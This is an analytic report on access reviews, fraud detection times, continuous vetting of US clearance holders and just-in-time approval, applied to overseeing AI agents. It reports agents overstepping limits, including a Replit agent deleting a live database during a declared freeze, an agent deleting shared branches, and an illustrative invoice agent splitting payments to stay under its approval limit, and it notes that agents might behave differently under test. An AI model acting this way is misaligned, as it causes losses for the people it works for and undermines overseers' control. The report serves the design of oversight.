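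The time students spent had no overall correlation with their accuracy. But six students finished in six minutes or less, and by the researchers' measure of accuracy, they left the department's permissions in a worse state, on average, than if they had done nothing. The students were also fairly good at judging their own performance, so Baumer and colleagues suggest asking reviewers how well they think they did. A company could recheck the decisions of those who were very fast or said they were unsure, provided that an honest answer did not get anyone into trouble.

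### Making removal the default

If reviewers tend to keep whatever is in place, a company might reverse the default so that a grant ends unless someone renews it. Baumer and colleagues tested a mild version of this by randomly dividing the students into three groups of 34. One group saw every permission marked "keep", one saw every permission marked "remove", and one had to choose without a preselected answer. All the students could change any answer before submitting.

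| Preselected answer | Average time | Excessive permissions removed (of 80) | Needed permissions removed (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 minutes | 60 | 8 |
| Keep | 19 minutes | 59 | 7 |
| Remove | 21 minutes | 64 | 13 |

The counts of removed permissions follow from the researchers' reported averages for total removals and accuracy. Preselecting "remove" led to about ten more removals than having no default, but about half of them were mistakes. The groups differed significantly in total removals but not in accuracy. Both defaults saved time, and students who saw "remove" preselected found the work less frustrating and less mentally demanding than those without a default.

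The balance would probably be worse in a real company, where most permissions are justified. If 22.8% of grants are bad and a "remove" default changes decisions as much as it did among the students, reviewers would remove about four needed grants for every extra bad one they removed. The ratio would be worse if bad grants were rarer. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Removing a needed right to read old invoices might cause a few minutes' delay, while leaving a bad payment right in place could cost the company thousands of dollars.

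Defaults matter most for people who don't review at all. One student in the "keep" group accepted every permission and one in the "remove" group rejected every permission, apparently because they didn't change the preselected answers. The first left all 80 excessive permissions in place, and the second removed all 80 that people needed.

A rule that ends permissions unless they are renewed goes further than preselecting an answer, because it also applies when the reviewer never opens the list. At the European company, it would have ended the 3,461 undecided permissions, almost four times as many as reviewers removed on purpose. If 22.8% of those were bad, the rule would have removed about 790 bad permissions, nearly doubling the campaign's result. It would also have ended about 2,670 permissions that employees needed, because a reviewer was ill or the software failed.

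A company can reduce this damage without giving up the default. It could send an unanswered question to a second reviewer before the grant lapses, or restore a lapsed grant quickly when its holder asks. It could also let only the dangerous grants lapse. Baumer and colleagues similarly suggest preselecting "remove" for critical permissions, such as access to servers, and "keep" for harmless ones, such as utility software. For the invoice agent, the right to pay suppliers could end each quarter unless the head of accounts renewed it, while the right to read current invoices continued.

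The students' results also suggest what better advice could achieve. Baumer and colleagues regrouped the decisions by whether the preselected answer happened to be right. Students removed 64 of the 80 excessive permissions when "remove" was preselected and 59 when "keep" was. Perfect advice still left 16 excessive permissions in place, even though the students had a document with the answers. But they did not know the advice was perfect, and might have followed it more closely if they had seen it prove right before. How much of the decision software could take over depends on how reliable automated reviewers are.

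### Reviewing an agent instead of an employee

The head of accounts sees her staff at work and hears when one of them changes jobs, but she may know much less about the invoice agent. An outside vendor may have set it up, the employee who requested it may have left, and its permissions may have names that mean nothing to her. The agent's job is probably the hardest to establish of the things that Jaferian and colleagues say a reviewer must understand, because its instructions can change while its title stays the same.

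Agents also lack the personnel records that make many employee reviews easy. Schira describes how a modern access system automatically removes people's access when the personnel department records that they have left or changed positions, and argues that periodic reviews then add little. For agents, only about a fifth of organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey had a formal decommissioning process. At a company without one, the periodic review may be the only time anyone checks whether an agent is still in use, which makes the review more valuable for agents than for employees.

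However, an agent can leave a far more complete record of its work than an employee does. If it has its own account and the company keeps the logs, the reviewer can see every use of every permission. The software could show, next to each permission, when the agent last used it, how often, and how many of the resulting entries staff had to correct. This would give the reviewer some evidence of whether the agent needs the permission and is fit to hold it.

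Usage records need interpretation, though. The invoice agent may use a certain ledger permission only when the company closes its books in December, so nine months without use wouldn't prove that the permission was unnecessary. Regular use doesn't prove that a permission is needed, either. If the agent searches all the folders it can open whenever it looks for an invoice, the log will show it reading the sold subsidiary's files every day, and a reviewer would have to know about the sale to recognize that the agent no longer needs them.

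Removing access from an agent should be less awkward than removing it from a colleague, since no one takes it personally, but the reviewer can still expect blame if supplier payments stop. Where a short interruption would do little harm, the company could suspend a permission for a week and check the log for refused requests, a test that employees would be unlikely to tolerate every quarter. The head of accounts would still have to decide whether the agent should use the permission, since a refused request would show only that it had tried to.

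Companies may also run many copies of the same agent. Several specialists interviewed by Baumer and colleagues favoured grouping similar permissions, so that a reviewer can make one careful decision instead of dozens of hasty ones. If 200 copies of the invoice agent have the same model, instructions and grants, and process the same kind of invoices, the head of accounts could review them together in half an hour, or nine seconds per copy. Half an hour would be enough to read a sample of the log and ask the vendor a question. A mistake would apply to all 200 copies, so the company would want a second person to check the decision, and the software would have to confirm that the copies were identical.

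## Trusted insiders: how long misconduct goes unnoticed, and what replaced the five-year check

An access review mainly checks whether someone still needs a permission, so it can miss that he is no longer fit to hold it. If an accountant has started paying an invented supplier, the head of accounts will still confirm his right to make payments, because he also pays the real suppliers. Researchers have measured how long dishonest employees go unnoticed and how they are eventually caught. The US government, which has to keep deciding whether to trust several million people with secrets and sensitive jobs, has largely replaced its scheduled reinvestigations with continuous automated checks. The research and the government's experience can help a company decide how often to check an AI agent, although agents differ from employees in important ways.

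### How long fraud lasts

*Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012), by CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, covers fraud in the US financial sector. It uses 67 frauds by insiders and 13 by outsiders, all from 2005 or later, selected from Secret Service case files. For 47 of the insider cases, CERT could date the person's hiring, the start of the fraud and its discovery. On average, the person had worked there for more than five years before the fraud began, and the fraud then ran for almost 32 months. Employers took nearly five more months to report it to law enforcement.

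The 32-month figure may be somewhat high. The researchers also give separate average durations for frauds that did and did not involve customers' personal information. Combining these gives an average of about 25 months across the 61 cases, a few of which were committed by outsiders.

Frauds by managers lasted 33 months on average, compared with 18 months for those by other staff. Among the other staff, accountants went undiscovered longest, at 41 months, and customer service employees were caught soonest, at 10. Cummings and colleagues suggest that managers had better access to information and less supervision, and that accountants were often the only people checking that others followed accounting procedures. One accountant added a fake employee to the payroll of a staffing agency and collected the wages for six years. The agency's owner, who supervised her, discovered the fraud when she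 noticed that a large sum was missing while preparing to buy a house.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, has a much larger and more recent collection of cases. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 frauds in 143 countries and territories, which ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median fraud lasted 12 months. A third lasted six months or less, 22% lasted more than two years, and 5% lasted more than five. Billing schemes, in which an employee gets the company to pay false or inflated invoices, lasted a median of 14 months.

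Half of the CERT cases lasted at least 32 months, so the gap between 12 months and 32 would remain even if both figures were medians. The choice of cases probably explains much of it. Nearly all the CERT insiders had criminal convictions, and Cummings and colleagues acknowledge that employers are more likely to pursue a prosecution when the offence is serious. ACFE's members also reported frauds that employers dealt with privately, and only 54% of their cases went to law enforcement. Neither collection includes undiscovered frauds, so the typical fraud may last longer than either figure suggests.

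In the CERT fraud cases, insiders worked apparently honestly for an average of five years before they began to steal, but that doesn't make the first five years safe. In ACFE's banking cases, almost half of the perpetrators had been with their employer for only one to five years. Neither study compares offenders with honest colleagues who had served equally long, so neither can show whether the risk rises or falls with length of service. Both show that many people pass the checks at hiring, work for years without known misconduct and then begin to steal. An employer therefore can't rely on the original background check for long, and a clean record since then offers only limited reassurance.

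### How long espionage lasts

Spies have stronger reasons than embezzlers to stay hidden, and some have a foreign intelligence service to help them. In 1985, US authorities arrested John Walker, a Navy radio specialist who had spied for 20 years. The Department of Defense responded by founding a research centre on personnel security, now called PERSEREC. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the centre, used public sources to compare 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences, grouped by when they began.

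| How long the espionage lasted | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepted before passing anything on | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Less than 1 year | 20% | 13% | 21% |
| 1 to 4.9 years | 34% | 22% | 33% |
| 5 years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

Herbig finds the fall in long spying careers heartening. However, the 1980s figures are unusual because many young servicemen tried to sell secrets that decade and failed at once. Excluding spies who were intercepted, the share who lasted at least five years was 40% in the earliest group, 42% in the 1980s and 25% since 1990. The whole decline comes in the most recent group, where the data are least complete. Someone who began spying in 2012 could not have reached five years by the end of the study, and anyone still undiscovered is missing from the data. Ana Montes, the Defense Intelligence Agency's top Cuba analyst,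 spied for Cuba for 17 years until her arrest in 2001. Marta Velazquez, who recruited her, had worked for Cuban intelligence since 1983, but the public learned of it only in 2013.

Many spies would also have escaped any check on people with security clearances. Of those who began spying after 1990, 43% held no clearance when they started. Some had an accomplice with access, some relied on what they remembered from a former job, and others passed on sensitive information that the government had never classified.

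### What the timing means for scheduled checks

If a fraud lasts 12 months and can begin on any day, a check every five years has a 20% chance of happening during it. For a fraud of 32 months, the chance is 53%. A ten-year interval halves both figures. These are only the chances that a check happens during the fraud, and whoever carries it out still has to notice something wrong.

A quarterly review would happen about four times during a 12-month fraud, so its main weakness is the evidence reviewers look at. In 57 of the 80 cases Cummings and colleagues studied, the offender relied on access granted for work or on a non-technical way around procedures. A reviewer with a list of permissions would have seen little wrong in most of these cases. A loan processor at one bank, for example, had full rights to change loan records, and used them to increase her own loans and withdraw the difference.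 A routine audit caught her because her loan file was missing documents, which a list of her access rights would not have shown.

The CERT evidence only weakly supports the alternative of checking employees when their circumstances change, which assumes that misconduct follows a crisis. Cummings and colleagues found that some offenders had money or personal problems, but no common event, such as a divorce, a bankruptcy or a change of duties, came immediately before the frauds.

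Leaving a job may be an exception. Two programmers in the CERT collection stole their employer's intellectual property when they wanted to work for a competitor. Another, recently dismissed, tricked someone into reactivating her remote access and used it for sabotage. The researchers were studying fraud and included these cases only because such cases worried banks, so the collection can't show how common this behaviour is among people who leave. But revoking access on departure takes little effort, and a former employee no longer needs it.

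### Who discovers misconduct

Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds in ACFE's cases. More than half of the tips came from employees, and about a third from customers and suppliers. Internal audits, the next most common route, uncovered 15% of the frauds, and management reviews 13%.

Cummings and colleagues found that audits uncovered a larger share of frauds, 41% of the cases with a known method of detection. Customer complaints, co-workers' suspicions and other non-technical means accounted for 39%, and fraud-detection software for 6%. But the method was known in only about 44 cases, and the researchers counted routine and impromptu audits together, so the share due to scheduled audits could be much smaller. ACFE's far larger sample is probably the better guide, and tips were also the most common means of detection in its banking cases, at 40%. Still, scheduled review seems to find a substantial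 minority of frauds, and a company that gave it up would need another way to find them.

How long a fraud lasted also varied with how the company discovered it, according to ACFE.

| How the fraud came to light | Median duration |
|---|---|
| Surveillance or monitoring | 6 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 7 months |
| Reconciliation of accounts | 8 months |
| Tip, internal audit or management review | 12 months |
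| External audit | 18 months |
| Notification by law enforcement | 24 months |

In the table, monitoring detects fraud about twice as fast as tips do, but that may be only because it catches the frauds that are easiest to spot. A clumsy theft could set off an alarm within months, while a careful one continues until a colleague becomes suspicious.

The same caution applies to surprise audits. Frauds lasted a median of 8 months at organisations that held them and 16 months at those that did not, which fits the evidence from Chilean fish markets that unpredictable inspections work better. But 17 of the 18 anti-fraud measures that ACFE examined were associated with shorter frauds. Organisations with a code of conduct discovered frauds after 12 months instead of 18, although a code of conduct does not detect fraud by itself. Well-run organisations probably find fraud sooner for many reasons, so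 part of the difference between organisations with and without surprise audits is likely due to other factors.

Job rotation and compulsory holidays were associated with a reduction in the time before fraud was detected, from 12 months to 8. They might work because someone else has to do the job for a while and may notice an unfamiliar supplier or a missing file. ACFE also lists refusing to take holidays among the warning signs associated with the largest losses.

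### From reinvestigation to continuous vetting

Before granting a security clearance, US agencies investigate the person's background and decide whether to trust them with classified information. Agencies used to repeat the investigation roughly every five years for people with Top Secret clearances and every ten for those with Secret clearances. In 2018, the government began a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0, which replaces these periodic reinvestigations with continuous vetting. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), testimony to Congress from a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that agencies enrol people in systems that automatically keep checking various sources of records. When a check finds something new, such as an arrest, the system produces an alert for officials to review.

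By the end of 2025, 74% of the workforce was enrolled in the new system, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, which is in charge of the reform. Agencies scheduled 7,716 periodic reinvestigations in the first three months of 2025 and 337 in the last three. People in national security positions are already enrolled, and the government plans to add everyone else it vets, including those in low-risk jobs, by September 2028.

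The one scheduled check that remains is a new background questionnaire that people with clearances must fill in every five years. It covers matters that may not appear in any database, such as close friendships with foreigners, but it relies on honest answers. Herbig describes a defence contractor in Hawaii, Benjamin Bishop, who had a Top Secret clearance and began an affair with a Chinese graduate student. His clearance obliged him to report contacts with foreigners, so he listed her under a masculine version of her name. He later gave her classified information about nuclear war plans and missile defences.

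### Three years earlier, or seven

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which conducts most US background investigations, estimates that continuous vetting reveals problem behaviour three years earlier on average for high-risk positions and seven years earlier for moderate-risk ones. The Performance Accountability Council reports these figures without showing how they were calculated, but a rough check is possible if high-risk positions were on the five-year cycle and moderate-risk ones on the ten-year cycle.

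By the formula for time to discovery, a perfect check every five years finds problems an average of 2.5 years after they begin, and a perfect check every ten years finds them an average of five years after. Continuous vetting could therefore save at most 2.5 years over the five-year check and five years over the ten-year check, even if it raised an alert the day a problem began. The official estimates of the time saved exceed these limits by six months and two years, respectively.

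One possible explanation is that the old investigations missed some problems. By the same formula, a five-yearly check finds problems three years late on average if it catches 91% of them each time, and a ten-yearly check finds them seven years late if it catches 83%. These catch rates are high compared with those in access reviews, but they would be believable if DCSA counted only problems that appear in official records. A reinvestigation would have searched many of the same records, so it should have found most of what the automated checks now find.

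Slow vetting may also explain some of the difference. In the summer of 2025, vetting for a high-risk position took 220 days from start to finish. If reinvestigations took as long, they would have revealed problems about 3.1 years late, close to the official figure. Vetting for moderate-risk positions took 109 days, which would raise the five years only to 5.3 and leave most of the difference unexplained. The estimate for high-risk positions looks reasonable, but the seven-year estimate for moderate-risk positions depends on assumptions that DCSA would need to explain.

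The council also reports that continuous vetting produces about 1.13 new actionable alerts per 100 people each quarter, or 4.5 per 100 people a year. This is rare evidence of how often the grounds for trusting someone change. In the formula for the cheapest review interval, that rate would be r = 0.045, compared with the 0.2 assumed for the invoice agent's payment right. If agents' grants became unjustified at the lower rate and nothing else changed, the cheapest interval for a perfect reviewer would lengthen from 26 days to 54. The true rate for people could be higher, because some problems never reach a record, or lower, because many actionable alerts presumably end with the person keeping the clearance.

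### The work that alerts create

Even when checks are automated, people still have to decide what each alert means. An unpaid debt may be the first sign of serious trouble, or a billing error that the person is already disputing. Czyz reports that alerts requiring review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to over 100,000 in the spring of 2025, or around 1,600 every working day. Part of the increase must reflect higher enrolment, so misconduct among government employees didn't necessarily triple.

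Reviewing these alerts still seems to be a good use of time. With four to five million people enrolled, 1.13 actionable alerts per 100 people would make roughly 45,000 to 57,000 per quarter. If the two sources count alerts in the same way, about half of those that officials review are worth acting on. By contrast, reviewers at the European company with a quarterly access review made about 77 decisions for every permission they removed. An official who opens an alert already has a specific reason to look at that person, while a manager working through a list of permissions usually has none.

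The benefit depends on how quickly officials deal with alerts. If an average case took them a year, one of the three years gained for high-risk positions would be lost. Old technology may add to the delay. The Department of Defense started work on a new vetting system in 2016 and expected to finish it in 2019, but now plans to finish in fiscal year 2027. In a GAO survey that Czyz cites, a third of agencies said these delays had disrupted their introduction of continuous vetting.

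The government's figures may also be unreliable. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) examined 305 statistics that seven agencies' clearance programmes had produced for one quarter of 2024, including some on continuous vetting. It found 63% of them inaccurate or incomplete, and most of the inaccurate ones were wrong by at least half. Of the figures on how long the clearance process took, 86% were inaccurate, mostly because the calculation method did not follow official guidance. GAO did not test DCSA's estimate of three and seven years, but it comes from a system with a poor record of measuring time.

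### What record checks miss

Continuous vetting can find only what is recorded in the sources it searches. A drink-driving arrest appears in police files whether or not the driver admits it. Theft from an employer may leave no trace outside the employer's systems until the police become involved, and espionage may leave no trace at all. Nothing in Herbig's account of Montes, for example, suggests that a search of police or financial records would have exposed her. She spied largely by passing on what she learned in a job she was doing very successfully.

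Periodic investigations and automated record checks may both fail when someone's condition changes quickly. Aaron Alexis, a contractor who shot and killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013, had passed repeated background investigations. Herbig notes that Alexis had spoken to medical and security staff about his mental health less than a month before the attack. An investigation held every five years was very unlikely to fall within that month. An automated check would have helped only if one of those conversations had been entered in a database it searched and an official had acted on the alert in time.

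Employers can fill part of this gap with their own records. Cummings and colleagues recommend logging and auditing what employees do online, especially accountants and managers. They also advise looking for patterns over time, because the longest frauds in their collection consisted of many small thefts. Frauds that lasted 32 months or more involved at least 18 thefts each, in the cases where the number was known. Requiring approval for transactions over $10,000 would not stop someone who took less each time, just as the invoice agent's payment limit did not stop it from splitting invoices.

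### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

An AI agent can abuse its authority in much the same way as an employee. It does not need to break into anything if its existing permissions are enough, and it can keep each action below the threshold for human review. Agents may also collect permissions as their tasks change. Cummings and colleagues often saw employees do this for years before anyone examined the permissions they had collected.

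The warning signs are different for an agent, though. Record checks on people work because trouble at home or with the law may help predict how they will behave at work. An invoice agent has no debts or private life, and it won't leave to join a competitor. Herbig finds that money was a motive for 28% of the Americans who began spying after 1990, and divided loyalties for 22%. Neither would explain why the invoice agent split its payments. A reviewer would have to look for the cause in its instructions, model or tools. The company could record changes to any of these as they happen, which it couldn't do with an employee's divorce, and use them to trigger a review.

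An agent leaves fuller records than an employee and is far easier to test. The company can give a copy of the agent an $8,000 invoice, see whether it splits the payment, and repeat the test a thousand times with different suppliers and instructions, which it couldn't do with an accountant. Personnel vetting relies on indirect signs largely because people's honesty is so difficult to test directly. A company that checked its agents only through indirect signs would be ignoring its best evidence. A company that does test its agents still needs logs of their real work, in case they behave differently under test.

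Better logs may have to make up for the loss of tips from colleagues. An accountant's colleagues see her new car, or notice that she never lets anyone else open the post. An agent that processes invoices overnight has no such colleagues, and if the software around it runs on copies of the same model, those copies may not recognise its mistakes. Suppliers can still complain, but their complaints help only if someone investigates them. At one bank in the CERT study, a temporary employee stole 12 deposit bags over three months. All 12 customers complained that their money had not reached their accounts, but the bank investigated only after the twelfth complaint. A company with an invoice agent should therefore send complaints about payments to someone who can read the agent's log and suspend its right to make payments.

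Identical copies of an agent can fail together more easily than employees can collude. Most dishonest employees in these studies worked alone or with outsiders, and only four of the 67 insider cases in the CERT collection were known to involve more than one employee. Employees who collude have to find partners and trust them not to talk. ACFE reports a median loss of $324,000 when three or more people took part in a fraud, compared with $55,000 for one. If 200 copies of an invoice agent receive a faulty new model on the same morning, all of them can begin making the same error without any coordination. For the same reason, having one copy approve another's payments would be a poor substitute for approval by a second person.

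This also makes averages less useful for planning. A rate of 1.13 actionable alerts per 100 people each quarter produces a fairly steady workload across several million people. A company with 200 copies of an agent might have no alerts for a year and then 200 in an hour. Those alerts would probably share a cause, so one careful investigation could resolve them all. Whether automated reviewers could handle a larger and more varied stream of alerts is a separate question.

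Another advantage of identical copies is that a fault in one is evidence about the others, wherever they run. If another company finds that the same model misreads credit notes, the head of accounts has good reason to test her own agent that day. Reports of such faults from vendors and other customers might be the closest equivalent to a police record for an agent. They would work only if companies shared them promptly and knew exactly which model their agents were using.

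The deterrent effect of punishment is harder to carry over from employees to agents. ACFE reports that employers dismissed 68% of the perpetrators in its cases, and the prospect of losing a career presumably keeps many other employees honest. A company can switch an agent off, but it should not assume that the threat of doing so influences the agent's behaviour. It would be safer to judge a review schedule for agents only by the faults the reviews reveal and how soon they reveal them, without counting on any deterrent effect.

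A compulsory holiday would be easier to arrange for an agent than for a person. For one week each quarter, the company could give the same invoices to another vendor's model, which would have no authority to make payments, and compare the two sets of proposed entries and payments. The invoice agent could keep working during that week. The head of accounts would need to review only the cases where the two disagreed, such as an $8,000 invoice that one of them proposed paying in two halves.

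## Just-in-time elevation: approving an agent's access when it is needed

Just-in-time elevation grants access when a task needs it, whereas access reviews and personnel vetting start from access that someone already has. Companies already use elevation for system administrators, who can delete data or give other people access. An administrator may need that power for only a few hours a month, but if she has standing access, anyone who breaks into her account can use that power at any time.

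### How elevation works for human administrators

Microsoft offers elevation through a service named Privileged Identity Management. It works with roles, which are bundles of permissions. The holder of an active role can use it at any time, while the holder of an eligible role has to activate it first and then gets the same access. An administrator who wants to restore a damaged database, for example, might go through these steps:

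1. Her company makes her eligible for the role, either permanently or between two dates, and limits it to certain databases.
2. When she needs the role, she requests activation, gives a reason and chooses how long she needs it. For roles in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, a company can set the maximum at between one and 24 hours, according to Microsoft's *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management*.
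3. She proves her identity again, for instance with a code from her phone.
4. If the role requires approval, the service emails the approvers, and the first to respond decides. She can't approve her own request. For roles in Entra, its directory of accounts, Microsoft gives approvers 24 hours, after which she has to submit a new request.
5. The role stops working when the time runs out.

If she activates the role for four hours a month, it is usable about 0.5% of the time. An attacker who got into her account at a random moment would almost certainly have to request the role and pass the same checks.

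Elevation also ties access to a task, so access that no task needs does little harm. If the invoice agent had to request each folder of old invoices before opening it, the sold subsidiary's folder would be out of reach even if nobody had thought about it, because no task should require that folder.

The checks can be superficial. A company can require a support ticket number with each request, but Microsoft doesn't compare the number with any ticketing system. In Microsoft's sample request for developers, the reason for wanting a role for five and a half hours is "test", and the sample approval gives "Trusted User" as its justification. These are placeholders, but the service would presumably accept the same words from a real approver. The process doesn't test whether the administrator is still fit to hold the role, so it relies on whatever the approver happens to know.

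Eligibility is also a kind of standing access. An administrator who changed jobs two years ago may still be eligible for her old role, and if it requires no approval, she can activate it whenever she likes. Microsoft therefore includes access reviews in the same service to check whether people still need the roles they can activate. A company that adopts elevation still has to review eligibility periodically, although failing to notice that someone no longer needs a role should matter less.

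### When an agent makes the requests

Microsoft Entra lets AI agents hold some administrator roles but blocks many of the most powerful ones. Software accounts can't approve requests in Entra, so a person has to answer them. This is manageable when an administrator activates a role twice a week, but an invoice agent that pays 200 suppliers a day and needs approval for each would send a request about every two and a half minutes of the working day.

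If each approval takes 30 seconds and costs $0.50, the company spends 100 minutes a day and about $25,000 a year on them. On the earlier illustrative figures, periodic review of the same payment right cost $141 a year, including the losses from lapses that it found late. But approvals can prevent a sudden loss, which periodic reviews almost never do. An approval is worth its cost if

q × p × H > a

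where q is the share of requests that are harmful, p is the chance that the approver refuses a harmful one, H is the loss it would cause and a is the cost of one approval. With a loss of $5,000, the invoice agent's payment limit, and an approver who never misses, approvals pay for themselves if more than one request in 10,000 is harmful. The threshold rises quickly as approvers get worse.

The company could approve fewer, longer elevations instead, but a time limit restrains an agent much less than it restrains a person. Microsoft doesn't allow role assignments shorter than five minutes, and in that time an agent might send hundreds of payments, far more than an administrator could. Limits on the number of payments, the total amount and the permitted suppliers would restrain the agent better.

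### How developers answer coding agents

The best evidence on how people handle such requests comes from coding agents, which write software by editing files and running commands on a developer's computer. One of these is Anthropic's Claude Code. For a long time, by default, it stopped before an action and displayed a permission prompt with the proposed command, which the developer could approve or refuse. Each approval covered a single action, which is about as short as an elevation can be.

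Users approved 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had reported 93% in March. The company doesn't explain the increase, which could reflect better models, less attentive users or a different mix of people.

Many developers also arrange to see fewer prompts. They can click "don't ask again", write a rule that always allows certain commands, or turn the prompts off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts off. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were very broad. Some allowed any command, and many more allowed anything written in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can also delete files. These developers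 had in effect turned just-in-time elevation back into standing access, and no access review would list the rules in their settings files.

People let agents run with automatic approval more often as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in.

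That may be a sensible way to supervise code, since a developer can usually undo a bad edit. But the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply technical context or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These are mostly complaints about the quality of the work. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, and an agent may need only one turn to delete a database, so the developer may interrupt too late to prevent it.

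### What a 97% approval rate shows

Careful and careless users could both have an approval rate of about 97%. If 97% of the commands were safe and useful, perfectly attentive users would approve 97% of them. If one prompt in 1,000 proposed something dangerous, users who approved every dangerous command would have an approval rate only 0.1 percentage points higher than users who refused them all. The approval rate is therefore very little evidence of the catch rate, as is the number of permissions that an access review removes.

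Anthropic suspects that users approve commands reflexively, partly because users of the same product reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Those rejections show that users are willing to say no, but a plan gives them much more to disagree with than a single command does, and someone who rejects a plan may only want a different design. A developer could read every prompt closely and still approve a far larger share of commands than of plans.

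Measuring the catch rate requires planting a command that people ought to refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

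The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it was deleted, so developers at work may do better. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study when it announced that software would approve actions in the user's place by default. Some of the fall from 17% to 5% may reflect differences between people, since testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Still, a true catch rate several times higher would leave most dangerous commands approved.

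For the invoice agent, an approver with a catch rate of 13.6% would be worthwhile only if more than one payment in about 1,400 were harmful. If the catch rate were 5%, the threshold would rise to one in 500. Either would be an alarming rate of harm for an agent that a company had decided to trust with money, so having the head of accounts approve every payment would probably waste their time.

The obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface for software developers were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If an agent that takes 500 actions a day had to ask only about irreversible ones, its owner would see about four requests a day. If fatigue caused the fall in the experiment, people would probably also read those four more carefully. Claude produced the estimate by classifying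 nearly a million actions, one at a time, from many kinds of agent. The share would be much higher for an agent whose job is to pay people.

### A deleted database and some deleted branches

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live production database while building an application for the investor Jason Lemkin. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing.

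On an ordinary day, a review that morning would have left the agent's access in place, because it needed the database to do its work. During the freeze, though, the agent had no need to change live data, and a reviewer who knew about the freeze could have removed that permission and prevented the deletion. Lemkin had in effect already decided that the agent should not change live data, but he gave this to the agent as an instruction, which it could disregard, instead of removing the permission. A quarterly review would have helped only if it had fallen within the freeze.

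A one-hour credential would probably have made no difference. The agent was in the middle of its work, so its credential would still have been valid, or its software would have renewed it.

An approval prompt would have had the best chance of preventing the deletion. Lemkin had already decided against any changes, so he would surely have refused a request to delete live data if he had understood it as one. But the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the clearly dangerous commands, and real ones can be harder to recognise. Anthropic's log of its own agents' misbehaviour includes attempts to run migrations on a production database. Migrations change how a database is organised, and developers often run them on test copies. The command can look much the same on a test copy as on a live database, so the prompt would have to state clearly that live data will be affected.

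In another incident from that log, there was no freeze to help a reviewer. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent deleted the branches on the shared server that matched a pattern, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. No access reviewer would have objected to the permission, since deleting branches is a normal part of a developer's work, and a short-lived credential would have been valid at the time. An approval prompt could have prevented the loss if it had listed the branches and shown that colleagues shared them.

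In both incidents, a company could have made requests for the dangerous permission rare. If the agent normally works on a copy of the database, any request to change the live one is unusual and deserves a careful look. The developer might see one such prompt a week, instead of finding it among 50 routine ones.

### Choosing permissions for each task

A company can also approve access once per task instead of once per action. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested a system that predicts from a task's description which permissions the task requires. The agent receives only those permissions, and only for that task. Changing access for each task is rarely practical for employees, because someone would have to do it many times a day, but an agent's tasks usually arrive as text that software can read.

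Noyan used 600 synthetic tasks for six departments of an invented company. Each task came with a list of the permissions it really needed, out of 15 possible ones, such as reading a database or emailing someone outside the company. He gave each permission between one and three points for risk, so an agent with all 15 had 31 points. A permission then had to pass three filters:

- a fixed list of what agents in that department could ever have
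- a small language model, trained on 500 of the tasks, that predicted what the task required
- fixed rules against dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and contacting outside websites, except in departments where company policy allowed them

The results on the other 100 tasks were as follows.

| Filters in use | Risk points removed | Tasks that lacked a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
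| None | 0% | 0% |
| Department list only | 27.9% | 2% |
| Language model only | 84.2% | 21% |
| All three | 84.4% | 23% |

The percentage of risk removed also counts the removal of permissions the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. With all three filters, the average task kept 4.85 points of risk, of which about 0.53 were unnecessary. A system that gave every task exactly what it needed would therefore have removed no more than about 86%. Noyan's system came close to that, but partly by refusing permissions it should have granted.

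Before the experiment, Noyan decided that the system would be fit for use only if fewer than 10% of tasks lacked a permission they needed and precision was at least 0.90. Precision here is the share of granted permissions that were needed, averaged over the different permissions. No version met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model given only six examples, left 11% of tasks without a permission they needed. But it gave 42% of tasks at least one unnecessary permission, compared with 23% for the trained model at similar settings.

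An agent that lacks a permission could ask a person for it instead of failing the task. With 100 tasks a day, people would handle requests from about 23 of them instead of approving hundreds of separate actions. Most of those requests would be legitimate, though, caused only by the system being too strict, and people might learn to approve them by habit too.

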